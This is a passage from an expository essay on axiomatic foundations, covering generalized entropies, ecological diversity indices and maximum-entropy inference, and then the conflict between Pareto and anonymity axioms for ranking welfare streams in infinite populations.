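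They also fixed the scale so that an even split into two classes scores 1. Under their rule, the example then scores 1 + ¼ × 0.889 = 1.222. They say little about why anyone should want the power α. They call the meaning of their other axioms clear, but say of this one only that the effect of refining a classification depends on α. Here too the new axiom came with a new purpose, and they mention no case where Shannon entropy gives the wrong result.

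The Brazilian physicist Constantino Tsallis arrived at the same formula, apart from the scale, in 1988. Tsallis (1988), in *Possible Generalization of Boltzmann-Gibbs Statistics*, started from multifractals, irregular structures that physicists describe with powers of probabilities, and simply postulated

S_q = k × (1 − p₁^q − … − pₙ^q) / (q − 1).

With k = 1 and q = 2, this is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 0.611 for the example. He didn't state a grouping rule, but his formula satisfies the one with squared weights. In the example, 0.611 = 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.444.

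With squared weights, the joint entropy of independent systems is no longer the sum of their separate entropies. The four results of tossing two fair coins have a probability of 1/4 each, so together the coins score 1 − 4/16 = 0.75, although each scores 0.5 by itself. In general, independent systems with entropies x and y have a joint entropy of x + y − xy at order 2. Tsallis himself pointed out that his entropies don't add, and he gave a transformation that makes them additive again, but it turns them into Rényi's.

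| | The example | What Shannon's grouping would require | Two fair coins | Sum for the two coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | 1.459 | 1.459 | 2 | 2 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 1.363 | 1.424 | 2 | 2 |
| Havrda and Charvát, order 2 | 1.222 | 1.444 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Tsallis, order 2 | 0.611 | 0.722 | 0.75 | 1 |

It is partly a matter of description which piece of the axiom has changed. Ilić and Stanković (2013), in *An axiomatic characterization of generalized entropies under analyticity condition*, say that Rényi changed the average, whereas Havrda, Charvát and Tsallis kept an ordinary average and changed the addition. In the example, the second choice contributes ½ × 0.444 = 0.222 on average. Combining this with the coin's 0.5 by the rule x + y − xy gives 0.611 again. (In general this average uses weights based on the squared probabilities. Here they happen to be ½ and ½.)

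Physicists eventually had something closer to a case against Shannon's formula. They want the entropy of a system to grow in proportion to its number of particles, N. Shannon entropy does this if the number of equally likely states grows exponentially with N, but not if it grows only as a power of N, as Tempesta (2015) points out in *Beyond the Shannon-Khinchin Formulation*. If there are N² states, for example, Shannon entropy rises only from 6.6 to 19.9 bits as N goes from 10 to 1,000. Tsallis entropy of order ½ is 2N − 2 for the same system, so it rises from 18 to 1,998, roughly in proportion to N.

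That general requirement from thermodynamics is a respectable reason to use another entropy for such systems, but it isn't a judgment about one list of probabilities. It also wasn't the original reason. In a later review, *Nonextensive statistics*, Tsallis still gave multifractals as the inspiration for the 1988 proposal.

Tempesta thinks physicists must replace the grouping axiom, because the remaining axioms are too weak by themselves. He compares this to Euclid's fifth postulate, which mathematicians had to replace, not just drop, to get new geometries. His replacement requires the joint entropy of independent systems to depend only on their separate entropies. Tsallis entropy meets this requirement because x + y − xy depends only on x and y.

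Csiszár doubts that the search for axioms has achieved much. He knows of two cases where it proved useful. In the paper by Havrda and Charvát, it led to a new information measure of practical interest. In Rényi's case, it started research that found a use for a measure nobody had cared about before.

### Ten species and twenty

Ecologists know Tsallis entropy of order 2 as the Gini–Simpson index, the chance that two individuals picked at random belong to different species. The index is 0.90 for a community of ten equally common species and 0.95 for one of twenty. Almost any biologist would say the second community is twice as diverse, but its index is less than 6% higher.

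The Gini–Simpson index has the same problem that Shannon's index had with the plague and the islands, but to a greater degree, because it can never exceed 1. If a thousand equally common species dwindle to a hundred equally common ones, the index falls from 0.999 to 0.990. Jost (2019), in *What do we mean by diversity*, warns that the extinction of 90% of the species may change the index by less than 1%.

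Ecologists also used the index to judge how similar two communities are, by dividing the average index within them by the index of the two pooled. A ratio close to 1 was supposed to mean that the communities are similar. Jost (2006), in *Entropy and diversity*, imagines 50 equally common bird species in Costa Rica and 50 others in Indonesia. The two places have no species in common, yet the ratio is 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99.

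He found the same thing in real data on 11,696 butterflies from the canopy and understory of a South American rainforest. On average, a species was more than 30 times as common in the layer it preferred as in the other. Yet the ratio was 0.95, which most ecologists would have taken to mean that the two layers had much the same butterflies.

Jost's remedy is again to convert the index into an equivalent number of equally common species, which ecologists call the effective number of species. An index of x gives an effective number of 1/(1 − x), which is 10 for the first community and 20 for the second. Dividing effective numbers gives 0.50 for the birds, the lowest possible value for two communities of equal size, and 0.59 for the butterflies.

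After the conversion, the three order-2 formulas give the same result. Rényi's 1.363, Havrda and Charvát's 1.222 and Tsallis's 0.611 all correspond to 2.57 equally likely outcomes, because all three depend only on the sum of the squared probabilities. The order still matters, since higher orders give more weight to common species. Shannon's 1.459, which is of order 1, corresponds to 2.75.

The verdicts about species were firm and changed ecologists' practice. Jost reports that biologists now usually convert their indices. But the verdicts didn't overturn an axiom of entropy. Jost puts the blame on biologists who reasoned about every index as if it were a count of species, and not on the indices.

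Grouping matters again when the communities differ in size, because you then have to decide how to average the entropy within them. For Shannon entropy, grouping requires weighting each community by its share of the total. For the Gini–Simpson index, ecologists have traditionally done the same, but physicists weight by the squares of the shares. Suppose one community makes up 90% of the total and has an index of 0.5, and the other makes up 10% and has an index of 0.9. The ecologists' average is 0.54 and the physicists' is about 0.505. Jost says that there are many other definitions, and that each keeps some of the theorems that hold for Shannon entropy but none keeps them all. Until this is resolved, he advises against using the index for such averages when the communities are unequal.

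Effective numbers also have a counterexample. They treat all species as equally different, so five species of rat get the same diversity as five species with very little in common. Jost readily admits this.

### Two late trains

The other dispute is about what to believe when you have too little information. Suppose you know that each of two trains is late on 20% of days, and nothing else. How often are both late? Any answer from 0% to 20% fits what you know. By the principle of maximum entropy, you should choose the probabilities that have the highest entropy among all those that fit. The answer then depends on which entropy you use:

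| Order of the entropy | Both late | Exactly one late | Neither late |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 6% | 28% | 66% |
| 1 (Shannon) | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| 2 | 0% | 40% | 60% |

Rényi and Tsallis entropies of the same order give the same answer, since each rises whenever the other does. Only Shannon entropy makes the trains independent, with both late on 4% of days (20% of 20%). At order 2, the answer is that the trains are never late on the same day, which is a strong conclusion to draw from two percentages.

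In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson published axioms for this kind of inference and appeared to prove that only Shannon entropy satisfies them. One axiom was that it should make no difference whether you handle independent information about independent systems separately or together. They took this to mean that if your information concerns each system separately, the probabilities you infer for the pair must be the products of those for the two systems. That requirement rules out the first and last rows of the table.

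The philosopher of physics Jos Uffink objected in 1995 that this is much stronger than the axiom sounds, because having no information about a connection between the trains differs from knowing that there is none. If you know that two systems are independent, you can consider only probabilities that are products, and then every order passes the test. For example, if two dice are known to be independent and each has a known average score, the sum of squared probabilities for the pair is the sum for one die times the sum for the other. So at order 2, where you minimise this sum, you get the same result whether you treat the dice together or separately. Uffink argued that the reasonable part of the axioms therefore allows a whole family of rules that maximise a Rényi entropy of some order.

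Uffink seems right about the logic. The stronger reading still has some merit, because any assumption about the trains' timetable needs a basis. Using order 2 produces a definite belief about how the trains are connected, based only on the choice of formula. In 2013, Steve Pressé and three co-authors made this complaint about Tsallis entropy and others like it, which they argued build biases into the inferred probabilities that the data don't justify.

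They criticized entropies that don't add up for independent systems, but adding up isn't enough to avoid the problem. Rényi's entropies do add up, and they give the same 0% for the trains. But they aren't subadditive. The entropy of the pair can exceed the sum of the separate entropies, as it did in the earlier train example, so independence no longer gives the maximum. Tsallis entropy of order 2 is subadditive, but it doesn't add up for independent systems. Shannon entropy satisfies both conditions, which together guarantee that independent trains have the highest entropy.

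Tsallis replied in 2015 that Shore and Johnson's axioms are inadequate for wide classes of complex systems, whose parts are strongly correlated, and should be generalised. Pressé and his co-authors rejected this the same year. Strong correlations don't seem to be a good argument against the axioms, because if you know how the parts of a system are correlated, you can add that as a constraint and still maximise Shannon entropy. Tsallis's reply is more convincing when physicists know that a system is correlated but can't write the correlation down as a constraint.

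Petr Jizba and Jan Korbel sided with Uffink in 2019. They proved that Shore and Johnson's axioms allow a one-parameter family of entropies, not just Shannon's, and gave examples from quantum physics and particle collisions. In 2020 they showed that a generalised version of Shannon's axioms leads to the same family.

There is a way to reach Shannon's answer that doesn't mention independent systems at all. Csiszár considers rules for revising an earlier guess when you learn something new. Apart from some technical conditions, he asks for three things:

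- Locality: if you get separate information about two groups of outcomes, what you infer about one group shouldn't depend on the information about the other.
- Transitivity: if you learn something in two steps, revising after each step should give the same result as revising once at the end.
- Weak scaling: if you learn only the total probability of two outcomes, you should keep the ratio between them.

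Suppose your guess for three outcomes is 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and you learn that the first two have a total probability of 0.3. Weak scaling changes them to 0.2 and 0.1. Minimising the squared differences instead would subtract 0.15 from each, giving 0.25 and 0.05, so the first outcome would go from twice as likely as the second to five times as likely. Csiszár proves that the only rule meeting all his conditions is to minimise relative entropy, the version of Shannon's measure that compares new probabilities with an earlier guess. If your initial guess is that all outcomes are equally likely, this is the same as maximising Shannon entropy, and the trains come out at 4%.

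These conditions are easier to accept than Shore and Johnson's strong reading, but they don't settle the dispute. They apply only if you have an earlier guess to revise, and someone who has no idea how the trains are connected may not want to start from four equally likely combinations. For inference without an earlier guess, Csiszár relies on an axiom he calls product consistency, which is close to the one Uffink criticised. His technical conditions also exclude in advance any rule that could assign zero probability to a possible event. The order-2 rule does this in the train example, so his set-up already includes a verdict much like the one most people would give about the 0%.

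In 2023 Andrea Somazzi and Diego Garlaschelli proposed an axiom that would narrow the family again. It requires that nothing about the order of the entropy can be inferred from a list of equal probabilities. For ten equally likely outcomes, Rényi entropy is log₂ 10 at every order, whereas Tsallis entropy is 0.90 at order 2 and 4.32 at order ½. Of the family that Uffink described and Jizba and Korbel derived, only Rényi entropy satisfies this axiom. But choosing Rényi over Tsallis doesn't change any row of the table, because the two always give the same verdict on the trains. Somazzi and Garlaschelli propose estimating the order from data, which someone who knows only the two percentages doesn't have.

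## Pareto and anonymity conflict in infinite populations

In an infinite population, the Pareto and anonymity axioms for ranking outcomes contradict each other, so at least one has to change, whatever people think about particular cases. Shannon's axioms for entropy, by contrast, are consistent, so nobody was forced to give up the grouping axiom.

Infinite populations come up in both economics and cosmology. Economists who study saving or climate policy often assume there will be no last generation, as the British philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey did in 1928 when he asked how much a nation should save. Pivato notes in *Population ethics in an infinite universe* that, on widely accepted cosmological theories, spacetime is probably infinite, in which case its population probably is too.

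Adding up everyone's welfare then doesn't help to compare outcomes. Bostrom (2016), in *Infinite ethics*, points out that a world with infinitely many happy people and infinitely many sad people contains infinite amounts of good and bad, and that no finite act seems to change either amount. Economists and philosophers therefore compare outcomes person by person, writing each outcome as a stream, an endless list x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) in which xᵢ is the welfare of person or generation i.

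### Two axioms that agree in finite populations

The two axioms each have a stronger and a weaker form:

- Strong Pareto: if someone is better off in x than in y and no one is worse off, x is better.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone is better off in x than in y, x is better.
- Strong anonymity: if y is any rearrangement of the welfare levels in x, the two are equally good.
- Finite anonymity: if y rearranges the levels of only finitely many people, the two are equally good.

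Both ideas are hard to reject. Someone who rejects Pareto objects to a gain that makes nobody worse off. Anonymity expresses impartiality, which the philosopher Henry Sidgwick defended by arguing that when people live makes no difference to the value of their happiness. Ramsey thought that discounting later enjoyments arose "merely from the weakness of the imagination".

In a finite population the axioms can't conflict. Rearranging welfare levels leaves their total unchanged, while a gain without a loss raises it, so no rearrangement is a Pareto improvement. If welfare can only be 0 or 1, the two axioms determine the whole ranking. Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams*, observes that they rank outcomes by the number of people at 1. If welfare can be anything between 0 and 1, the axioms leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. For two random outcomes with ten people, Pareto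 alone ranks the pair 0.2% of the time, and Pareto with anonymity ranks it 18% of the time.

Finite and strong anonymity are also equivalent in a finite population, because every rearrangement moves finitely many people. Someone who accepted impartiality with finite populations in mind never had to choose between them.

### Rearrangements that make people better off

Compare these two streams:

1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

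1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

The two streams differ only in that the second person has 0 in the first stream and 1 in the second, so the second stream is better by strong Pareto. But each stream contains infinitely many 1s and 0s. You can match the first 1 in one stream with the first 1 in the other, the second with the second, and so on, and do the same with the 0s. Each stream is therefore a rearrangement of the other, and the two are equally good by strong anonymity.

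Weak Pareto also conflicts with anonymity, although it doesn't apply to the example above, where only one person gains. The forum post *Change the labels, undo infinitely good improvements* gives an example in which everyone gains. Suppose there is one person for every integer, …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …, and person i has welfare i. If everyone gains one unit, person i has i + 1, and the outcome is better by weak Pareto. But there is still exactly one person at each level, so the new outcome is a rearrangement of the old one.

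Unlimited welfare isn't to blame. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, presents an example by Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel in which welfare stays between 0 and 2. The odd-numbered generations are listed backwards here to make the pattern visible:

| Generation | … | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | … | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 1½ | 1¾ | 1⅚ | … |
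| After | … | 1/3 | 1 | 1½ | 1¾ | 1⅚ | 1⅞ | … |

Each generation takes over the level of its neighbour on the right. Everyone gains, and the levels are the same as before.

In both examples the chain of people never closes. If people pass their levels round a finite circle, one person can gain only if another loses. In the 2009 paper, Lauwers proved that a rearrangement can produce a Pareto improvement exactly when it contains an endless chain. Allowing only the other rearrangements doesn't remove the conflict with Pareto, because it can return when they are combined. Suppose the stream is 1, 0, 1, 0, …. Swapping persons 1 and 2, persons 3 and 4, and so on gives 0, 1, 0, 1, …. Leaving person 1 alone and swapping persons 2 and 3, persons 4 and 5, and so on then gives 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …. Each step only swaps pairs, but the final stream is the original one with person 1 reduced from 1 to 0.

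Strong anonymity has another consequence that many people would immediately reject. It implies that an outcome in which 99 of every 100 generations have welfare 1 and the rest have 0 is no better than one in which only 1 of every 100 has welfare 1 and the rest have 0, because each outcome is a rearrangement of the other.

There is still a reason to accept the axiom. Different climate policies lead to different people being born, and *Treating future people impartially implies avoiding future lives with low well-being* argues that there is then no natural way to match the people in one future with those in another. If "person 2" just means the second entry on a list, it is unclear why the order of the list should matter. But the same argument weakens the case for Pareto, which relies on comparing the same person's welfare across outcomes.

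### No continuous ranking

Finite anonymity is compatible with strong Pareto. You can consistently rank x above y whenever some rearrangement of finitely many people's levels in x leaves no one worse off than in y and someone better off. But this ranking doesn't compare most pairs, including 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, …, and difficulties begin when you want every pair ranked.

In *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, Diamond (1965) studied which axioms commit a planner to impatience. He included a theorem, credited to Menahem Yaari, that no complete and transitive ranking satisfies all three of strong Pareto, finite anonymity and continuity. Continuity here means that if every stream in a sequence is at least as good as x, and the largest difference for any one person between those streams and y shrinks to zero along the sequence, then y is also at least as good as x.

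The conflict arises in a stream where person 1 has welfare 1 and the others come in blocks: 0, ½; then 0, ⅓, ⅔; then 0, ¼, ½, ¾; and so on. One block has a thousand people, whose levels run from 0 to 0.999. If each of them moves up one step, the top person gets person 1's level of 1, and person 1 gets the leftover 0. By finite anonymity, the result is as good as the original. Person 1 loses 1, and the thousand people in the block gain 0.001 each.

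With the block of a million, the gains are a millionth each, and larger blocks make them smaller still. So streams exactly as good as the original come as close as you like to one in which person 1 drops to 0 and nobody gains. By continuity, that stream is at least as good as the original, but by strong Pareto it is worse.

Continuity seems the least convincing of the three axioms in this example. The gain per person shrinks toward zero, but the number of people who gain grows just as fast, and this kind of continuity ignores that growth. Lauwers calls continuity a rather technical condition and notes that it depends on how you measure the distance between streams. On one such measure, every ranking is continuous. So for several decades, someone could reasonably think that the problem in Diamond's theorem lay with continuity.

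### No numerical measure

Basu and Mitra (2003), in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity*, proved that no function, continuous or not, can assign a real number to every stream and satisfy both finite anonymity and strong Pareto. This holds even if the only possible welfare levels are 0 and 1.

The fractions between 0 and 1 can be listed in some order, such as ½, ⅓, ⅔, ¼, ¾ and so on, with one person assigned to each. Every real number r between 0 and 1 then defines a stream in which a person has welfare 1 if her fraction is below r and 0 otherwise. Each stream can be improved by giving welfare 1 to the first person on the list who has 0. By strong Pareto, the improved stream must have a higher value of W, so each r has its own interval, from the value of its stream to the value of the improved stream.

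The intervals for two different numbers can't overlap. Take 0.6 and 0.65:

| Person's fraction | ½ | ⅓ | ⅔ | ¼ | ¾ | ⅕ | ⅖ | ⅗ | ⅘ | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream for 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | … |
| Improved stream for 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | … |
| Improved stream, two people swapped | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | … |
| Stream for 0.65 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | … |

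Pareto can't compare the second row with the fourth, because person ⅔ does better in one and person ⅗ in the other. Swapping those two people gives the third row, which by finite anonymity is as good as the second. The third and fourth rows agree as far as the table goes, but infinitely many fractions lie between 0.6 and 0.65. The person assigned to ⅝, for instance, has 0 in the third row and 1 in the fourth. So the stream for 0.65 is better than the improved stream for 0.6, and its interval starts above the point where the other one ends. The same argument works for any two real numbers. (If the improvement already went to someone whose fraction lies between them, no swap is needed.)

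W would therefore need a separate interval for every real number between 0 and 1. Each interval contains a fraction that lies in none of the others. All the fractions can be put in a list, so these real numbers could be listed too. Georg Cantor proved that impossible, so W doesn't exist.

Weakening Pareto helps only a little. Crespo, Nuñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2009), in *On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams*, reached the same impossibility with a condition that requires an outcome to rank higher only when infinitely many people gain. With weak Pareto, whether a measure exists depends on which welfare levels are possible. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, strengthened weak Pareto slightly, so that an outcome is better if no one loses and all but finitely many people gain. They proved that a numerical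 measure can satisfy both this condition and finite anonymity exactly when the possible levels don't include a set ordered like the integers, with no highest or lowest level. The two examples in which everyone gains from a rearrangement both used such a set.

Without a ladder, their measure satisfies even strong anonymity. If the levels are 1, 2, 3 and so on, it ranks the stream with fewer people at level 1 as better, breaks ties by the number at level 2, and continues upwards, but stops at the first level that infinitely many people share. This stopping rule violates strong Pareto, because if infinitely many people are at the bottom in both streams, raising one of them makes no difference to the ranking.

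### A ranking that nobody can write down

Things can be ranked without being given numbers. In 1980 Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that a complete ranking satisfying strong Pareto and finite anonymity exists. He started from an incomplete ranking, like the one that compares streams after finitely many swaps, and used a general lemma to fill in the missing comparisons without contradiction.

The lemma relies on the Axiom of Choice, which states that for any collection of non-empty sets, there is a way to pick one member from each, even if no rule specifies which. Bertrand Russell illustrated this with a man who has infinitely many pairs of shoes and socks. He can pick the left shoe from every pair, but nothing distinguishes one sock from the other, so he needs the axiom to pick a sock from each pair. Svensson's proof likewise gives no way to find out how the ranking compares two particular streams.

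In 2003 Fleurbaey and Michel conjectured that this was unavoidable. Zame confirmed it in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (2007), using random streams. A simple version of the argument uses strong Pareto and levels of 0 and 1. A fair coin toss sets each person's level in each of two streams, A and B, and the question is how likely A is to be better.

1. Finite swaps don't affect the answer. By a theorem of probability, an event of this kind has a probability of 0 or 1, if it has one at all.
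2. A and B are equally likely to be the better stream. Both probabilities can't be 1, so both are 0, and A and B are almost certain to be equally good.
3. Reverse the coin toss for the first person in A. The new stream is just as random, so it too is almost certain to be as good as B, and therefore as good as A.
4. But the first person is now better or worse off and nobody else has changed, so by strong Pareto the new stream can't be as good as A.

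The event "A is better than B" therefore cannot have a probability, which makes it a non-measurable set. Robert Solovay showed in 1970, assuming that a certain very large infinite number can consistently exist, that mathematics without the full Axiom of Choice can be consistent even if every set of real numbers is measurable. No such ranking exists in that version of mathematics, which still has a weaker choice axiom that covers nearly everything economists use. Zame also proved that even with the full axiom, nobody can define a ranking by a formula and then prove that it meets the requirements.

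One well-known claim in Zame's paper, that any such ranking would treat almost all pairs of streams as equally good, is wrong. In a correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen slightly modified Svensson's argument to prove that some of these rankings place one stream strictly above the other in almost all pairs. The error doesn't affect the other theorems, because their proofs assume that the events have probabilities and then derive a contradiction, as the steps above do.

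Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached a similar conclusion without using probability. Lauwers takes an infinite set of dates and lets two groups of generations take turns being well off, changing places at each date. This gives two streams, one for each group. He then sorts all infinite sets of dates into two bins, according to whether the second stream is better than the first. Deleting some of a set's dates can always move it to the other bin, so no infinite set has all its infinite subsets in one bin. Mathematicians already knew that proving such a sorting exists requires more than the weaker choice axiom. The proof needs only two welfare levels and a Pareto condition that applies when infinitely many people gain.

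The mathematician Hermann Weyl compared a proof like Svensson's to an announcement that a treasure exists, without its location. Lauwers adds that in this case nobody will ever find it. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) concludes, for a closely related pair of axioms, that a policy maker can't act on the mere existence of a ranking. All the rankings agree on the pairs that Pareto and finite swaps already settle, but a policy maker could work those out without them. Anyone who wants a ranking that people can apply has to leave some pairs unranked, or weaken Pareto or even finite anonymity.

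## Which axiom gave way in infinite populations

Most economists who faced the conflict between Pareto and anonymity kept strong Pareto and weakened anonymity to finite anonymity. This combination allows rules that count people in a fixed order, and the first rules proposed were of this kind.

### Rules that count people in order

In 1965 the economists Atsumi and von Weizsäcker each proposed comparing streams by their running totals. Under the catching-up criterion, x is at least as good as y if, from some person onwards, the running total of x is never below that of y. The stricter overtaking criterion ranks x above y only if the total of x stays higher from some person onwards, and ranks them equally only if the totals stay equal from some person onwards.

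The catching-up and overtaking criteria disagree about 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, …. The first stream's running total is higher after every odd-numbered person and equal after every even-numbered one, so catching-up ranks it as better, but overtaking leaves the pair unranked. Both criteria satisfy strong Pareto, because a gain stays in the running total forever. They also satisfy finite anonymity, because swapping the levels of finitely many people doesn't change the running total once all of them have been counted.

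The weakness of both criteria is that their rankings depend on the order in which people are listed. *Infinite Utilitarianism* (Lauwers and Vallentyne 2004) compares the stream 1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, … with one in which everybody has 0. The running totals of the first stream are 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, …, always above 0, so both criteria rank it higher. But it contains infinitely many people at 1 and infinitely many at −1, so you can list the same people as −1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, …. The totals are then always below 0, and both criteria rank 0 for everybody higher, though nobody's welfare has changed.

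If the entries are generations, ordering them by birth is not arbitrary, but Ramsey argued that a person's place in time shouldn't matter. And if infinitely many people live in one generation, there is no natural order to count them in. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, conclude that finite anonymity does not fully capture impartiality, since it allows these criteria.

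*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) has the same difficulty. It values streams with hyperreal numbers, an extension of the ordinary numbers in which an infinite total gets larger if you add 1 to it. Rearranging infinitely many terms of a stream can change its value, though rearranging finitely many can't. According to the paper, this dependence on order is more awkward for people spread through space, which has no privileged starting point, and the theory would need substantial further development to work in a physically realistic universe.

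Discounting gives up even finite anonymity. You multiply each generation's welfare by a weight that shrinks with its date, and add the results. If welfare has an upper and a lower limit, every total is finite, so the rule ranks every pair of streams and satisfies strong Pareto. But it treats generations unequally. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one death today counts as much as about 145 deaths in 500 years. Without limits on welfare, discounting can violate Pareto too, as the post *on infinite ethics* points out. If welfare doubles from each person to the next while the weights halve, the discounted total is infinite, and it is still infinite if everyone's welfare is a million times higher.

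One way to reduce the bias toward people born earlier is to compare populations by their discounted total welfare as the discount rate approaches zero. Swapping two people then makes no difference to the ranking. But Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, notes that this rule still ranks the welfare sequence 2, 1, 2, 1, … above 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, …, even though both could describe the same people with the same welfare, born in a different order.

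### Rearranging both outcomes together

Goodman and Lederman replace finite anonymity with permutation invariance, which says that if x is at least as good as y, this must remain true when the people in both outcomes are rearranged in the same way. Comparisons therefore can't depend on which people are which, but an outcome need not be exactly as good as every rearrangement of it, as strong anonymity requires. Permutation invariance is compatible with the Pareto axiom because a Pareto improvement is still one after both outcomes are rearranged in the same way. Overtaking and catching-up violate permutation invariance, because relisting the people turns 1, 1, −1, … into −1, −1, 1, … and leaves the all-zero outcome unchanged, yet reverses the verdict between them.

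The ranking that Goodman and Lederman favour is based on each person's gain or loss in moving from one outcome to the other. The move is an improvement if total gains exceed total losses, and a worsening if losses exceed gains. An infinite total exceeds any finite one, but if both totals are infinite, the outcomes are unranked. So it is an improvement if one person loses 100 and everyone else gains 1, regardless of the order in which people are counted. But if 99 of every 100 people have welfare 1 in one outcome and 0 in another, while the remaining person has the reverse, total gains and total losses are both infinite. The ranking therefore leaves the two outcomes unranked, although most people would find them easy to compare.

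Any other ranking that did better here would break an axiom. The earlier sequences 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … can be called Odd and Even, after the people who do well in each.

1. Swap persons 1 and 2, persons 3 and 4, and so on, in both. Odd becomes Even and Even becomes Odd. So if either were better, it would also be worse. At most they are equally good.
2. Lower person 1 in Odd to 0. By strong Pareto the lowered stream, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, …, is worse than Odd. If Odd and Even were equally good, it would be worse than Even too.
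3. Leave person 1 alone and swap persons 2 and 3, persons 4 and 5, and so on. The lowered stream and Even change places, so the lowered stream would also be better than Even.

Since that is a contradiction, Odd and Even aren't equally good either, and must be unranked.

When welfare can take more than two levels, Goodman and Lederman need another axiom, quasi-independence. It says that if x is at least as good as y, the ranking must stay the same when each person's welfare in x, and likewise in y, is averaged in the same fixed proportions with her welfare in a third outcome. This resembles the independence axiom, but it averages welfare levels instead of mixing probabilities. They prove that if each outcome contains only finitely many different levels, their ranking makes every comparison that any ranking satisfying the three axioms could make.

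This is more useful than a bare impossibility theorem, because someone who wants more comparisons can see from it what to give up. Without quasi-independence, for example, a ranking can treat a change as an improvement when infinitely many people gain 2 and infinitely many others lose 1. Quasi-independence also excludes some egalitarian views, so there are separate reasons to doubt it.

### Whether more is always better

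Lauwers and Vallentyne had arrived at the same ranking twenty years earlier, while defending Pareto against Joel David Hamkins and Barbara Montero. In *With infinite utility, more needn't be better* (2000), Hamkins and Montero rejected even weak Pareto. They imagined a soccer team with a player for every integer, where player k has talent k. A trainer then raises every player's talent by one unit. The team has the same talent levels as before, so in their view it is no better. They generalized this to the principle that outcomes with the same pattern of value are equally good. Where the people have no natural order, this isomorphism principle amounts to strong anonymity.

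Lauwers and Vallentyne first asked whether talent belongs to players or to positions. If each player improves by one unit and then takes the position of the player who was one unit better, the talent in every position is unchanged, and they agree that the team is no better. They reject that verdict only if the talent in every position rises. Pareto has to apply to whatever fundamentally matters, which may be positions for a soccer team but is most naturally people in ethics.

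Their main argument starts from two principles that Hamkins and Montero accepted. Outcomes with finite totals are ranked by those totals, and an outcome in which nobody is worse off is at least as good. Suppose every position has talent 0. Raising one of them to 1 is an improvement, because the total rises from 0 to 1. Raising all the others to 1 can't make things worse, because nobody loses. So a team of 1s is better than a team of 0s.

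That covers one uniform gain. To cover all of them, Lauwers and Vallentyne add zero independence, the axiom that adding the same outcome to two others, position by position, never changes which of the two is better. Adding talent k at position k turns the team of 0s into the original team before training, and the team of 1s into the original team after training. Since the team of 1s is better than the team of 0s, the training is an improvement. The same reasoning gives strong Pareto in general.

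The choice then depends on whether zero independence or isomorphism is more believable. For utilitarians, both hold in every finite population, so finite cases can't decide between them. Lauwers and Vallentyne argue that a utilitarian needs to know only how much each person gains or loses, not where each person's zero lies. They concede that someone can consistently deny this, and anyone who thinks the trained team is no better already has a counterexample. But isomorphism implies that if infinitely many people have welfare 1 and infinitely many more join them at the same level, the newcomers add nothing, because the pattern is unchanged. This is awkward for Hamkins and Montero (2000), who criticise a rival principle in *Utilitarianism in Infinite Worlds* for contradicting the idea that adding utility makes a world better.

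Askell also discusses Hamkins and Montero's example of two lives. Dan and Daniela both travel from hell to heaven over an eternity without beginning or end, gaining one unit of happiness each day, and Dan is always one day ahead. Hamkins and Montero say that you should be indifferent between the two lives, although Dan is happier every day. Askell replies that Pareto for people doesn't favour Dan, because it compares the same people in two worlds, not two different people. The example counts against Pareto only if days are what fundamentally matters. That seems right, and it is the same point as the earlier one about positions.

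One of Lauwers and Vallentyne's own axioms was also revised. They claimed that their ranking satisfies a principle about transfers: if U is better than V, it stays better when people above zero give welfare to people below zero without either side crossing zero. Goodman and Lederman found a counterexample. In U, half the people have 2 and half have −2. V is the same except that the happier half have only 1. U is better by Pareto, and transfers can bring everyone in U to 0. Infinitely many people are then better off than in V and infinitely many are worse off, so the ranking leaves the two outcomes unranked. Goodman and Lederman repaired the theorem by limiting the principle to comparisons with an outcome in which everybody has 0, though they doubt that anyone who didn't already accept the ranking would accept the limited version.

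### Keeping strong anonymity

Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2022), in *Maximal sensitivity under Strong Anonymity*, keep the axiom that most others weakened and ask how much of Pareto can survive beside it. They add four conditions:

- Monotonicity: raising people's welfare never makes an outcome worse.
- Continuity, in the same sense as in Diamond's theorem.
- Minimal equity: a gain to a poorer person is worth some loss to a richer one, if the loss is small enough.
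- Consistency about newcomers: adding one person at a given level is acceptable exactly when adding infinitely many at that level is.

Under these conditions, one person's gain can count only if all but finitely many others are already better off than she is by some margin. Her gain therefore doesn't count if infinitely many people are as badly off as she is.

Minimal equity matters more here than one would expect. Suppose that infinitely many people have 1 and infinitely many have 0. By strong anonymity, raising one person from 0 to 1 makes no difference, since the result is a rearrangement. Now let someone at 1 rise slightly while someone else falls from 1 to 0. If the rise is small enough, minimal equity implies that this is no improvement. Raising the second person back to 1 makes no difference, again by strong anonymity. So the slight rise alone is no improvement, and you can repeat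 the argument for as many further rises as you like.

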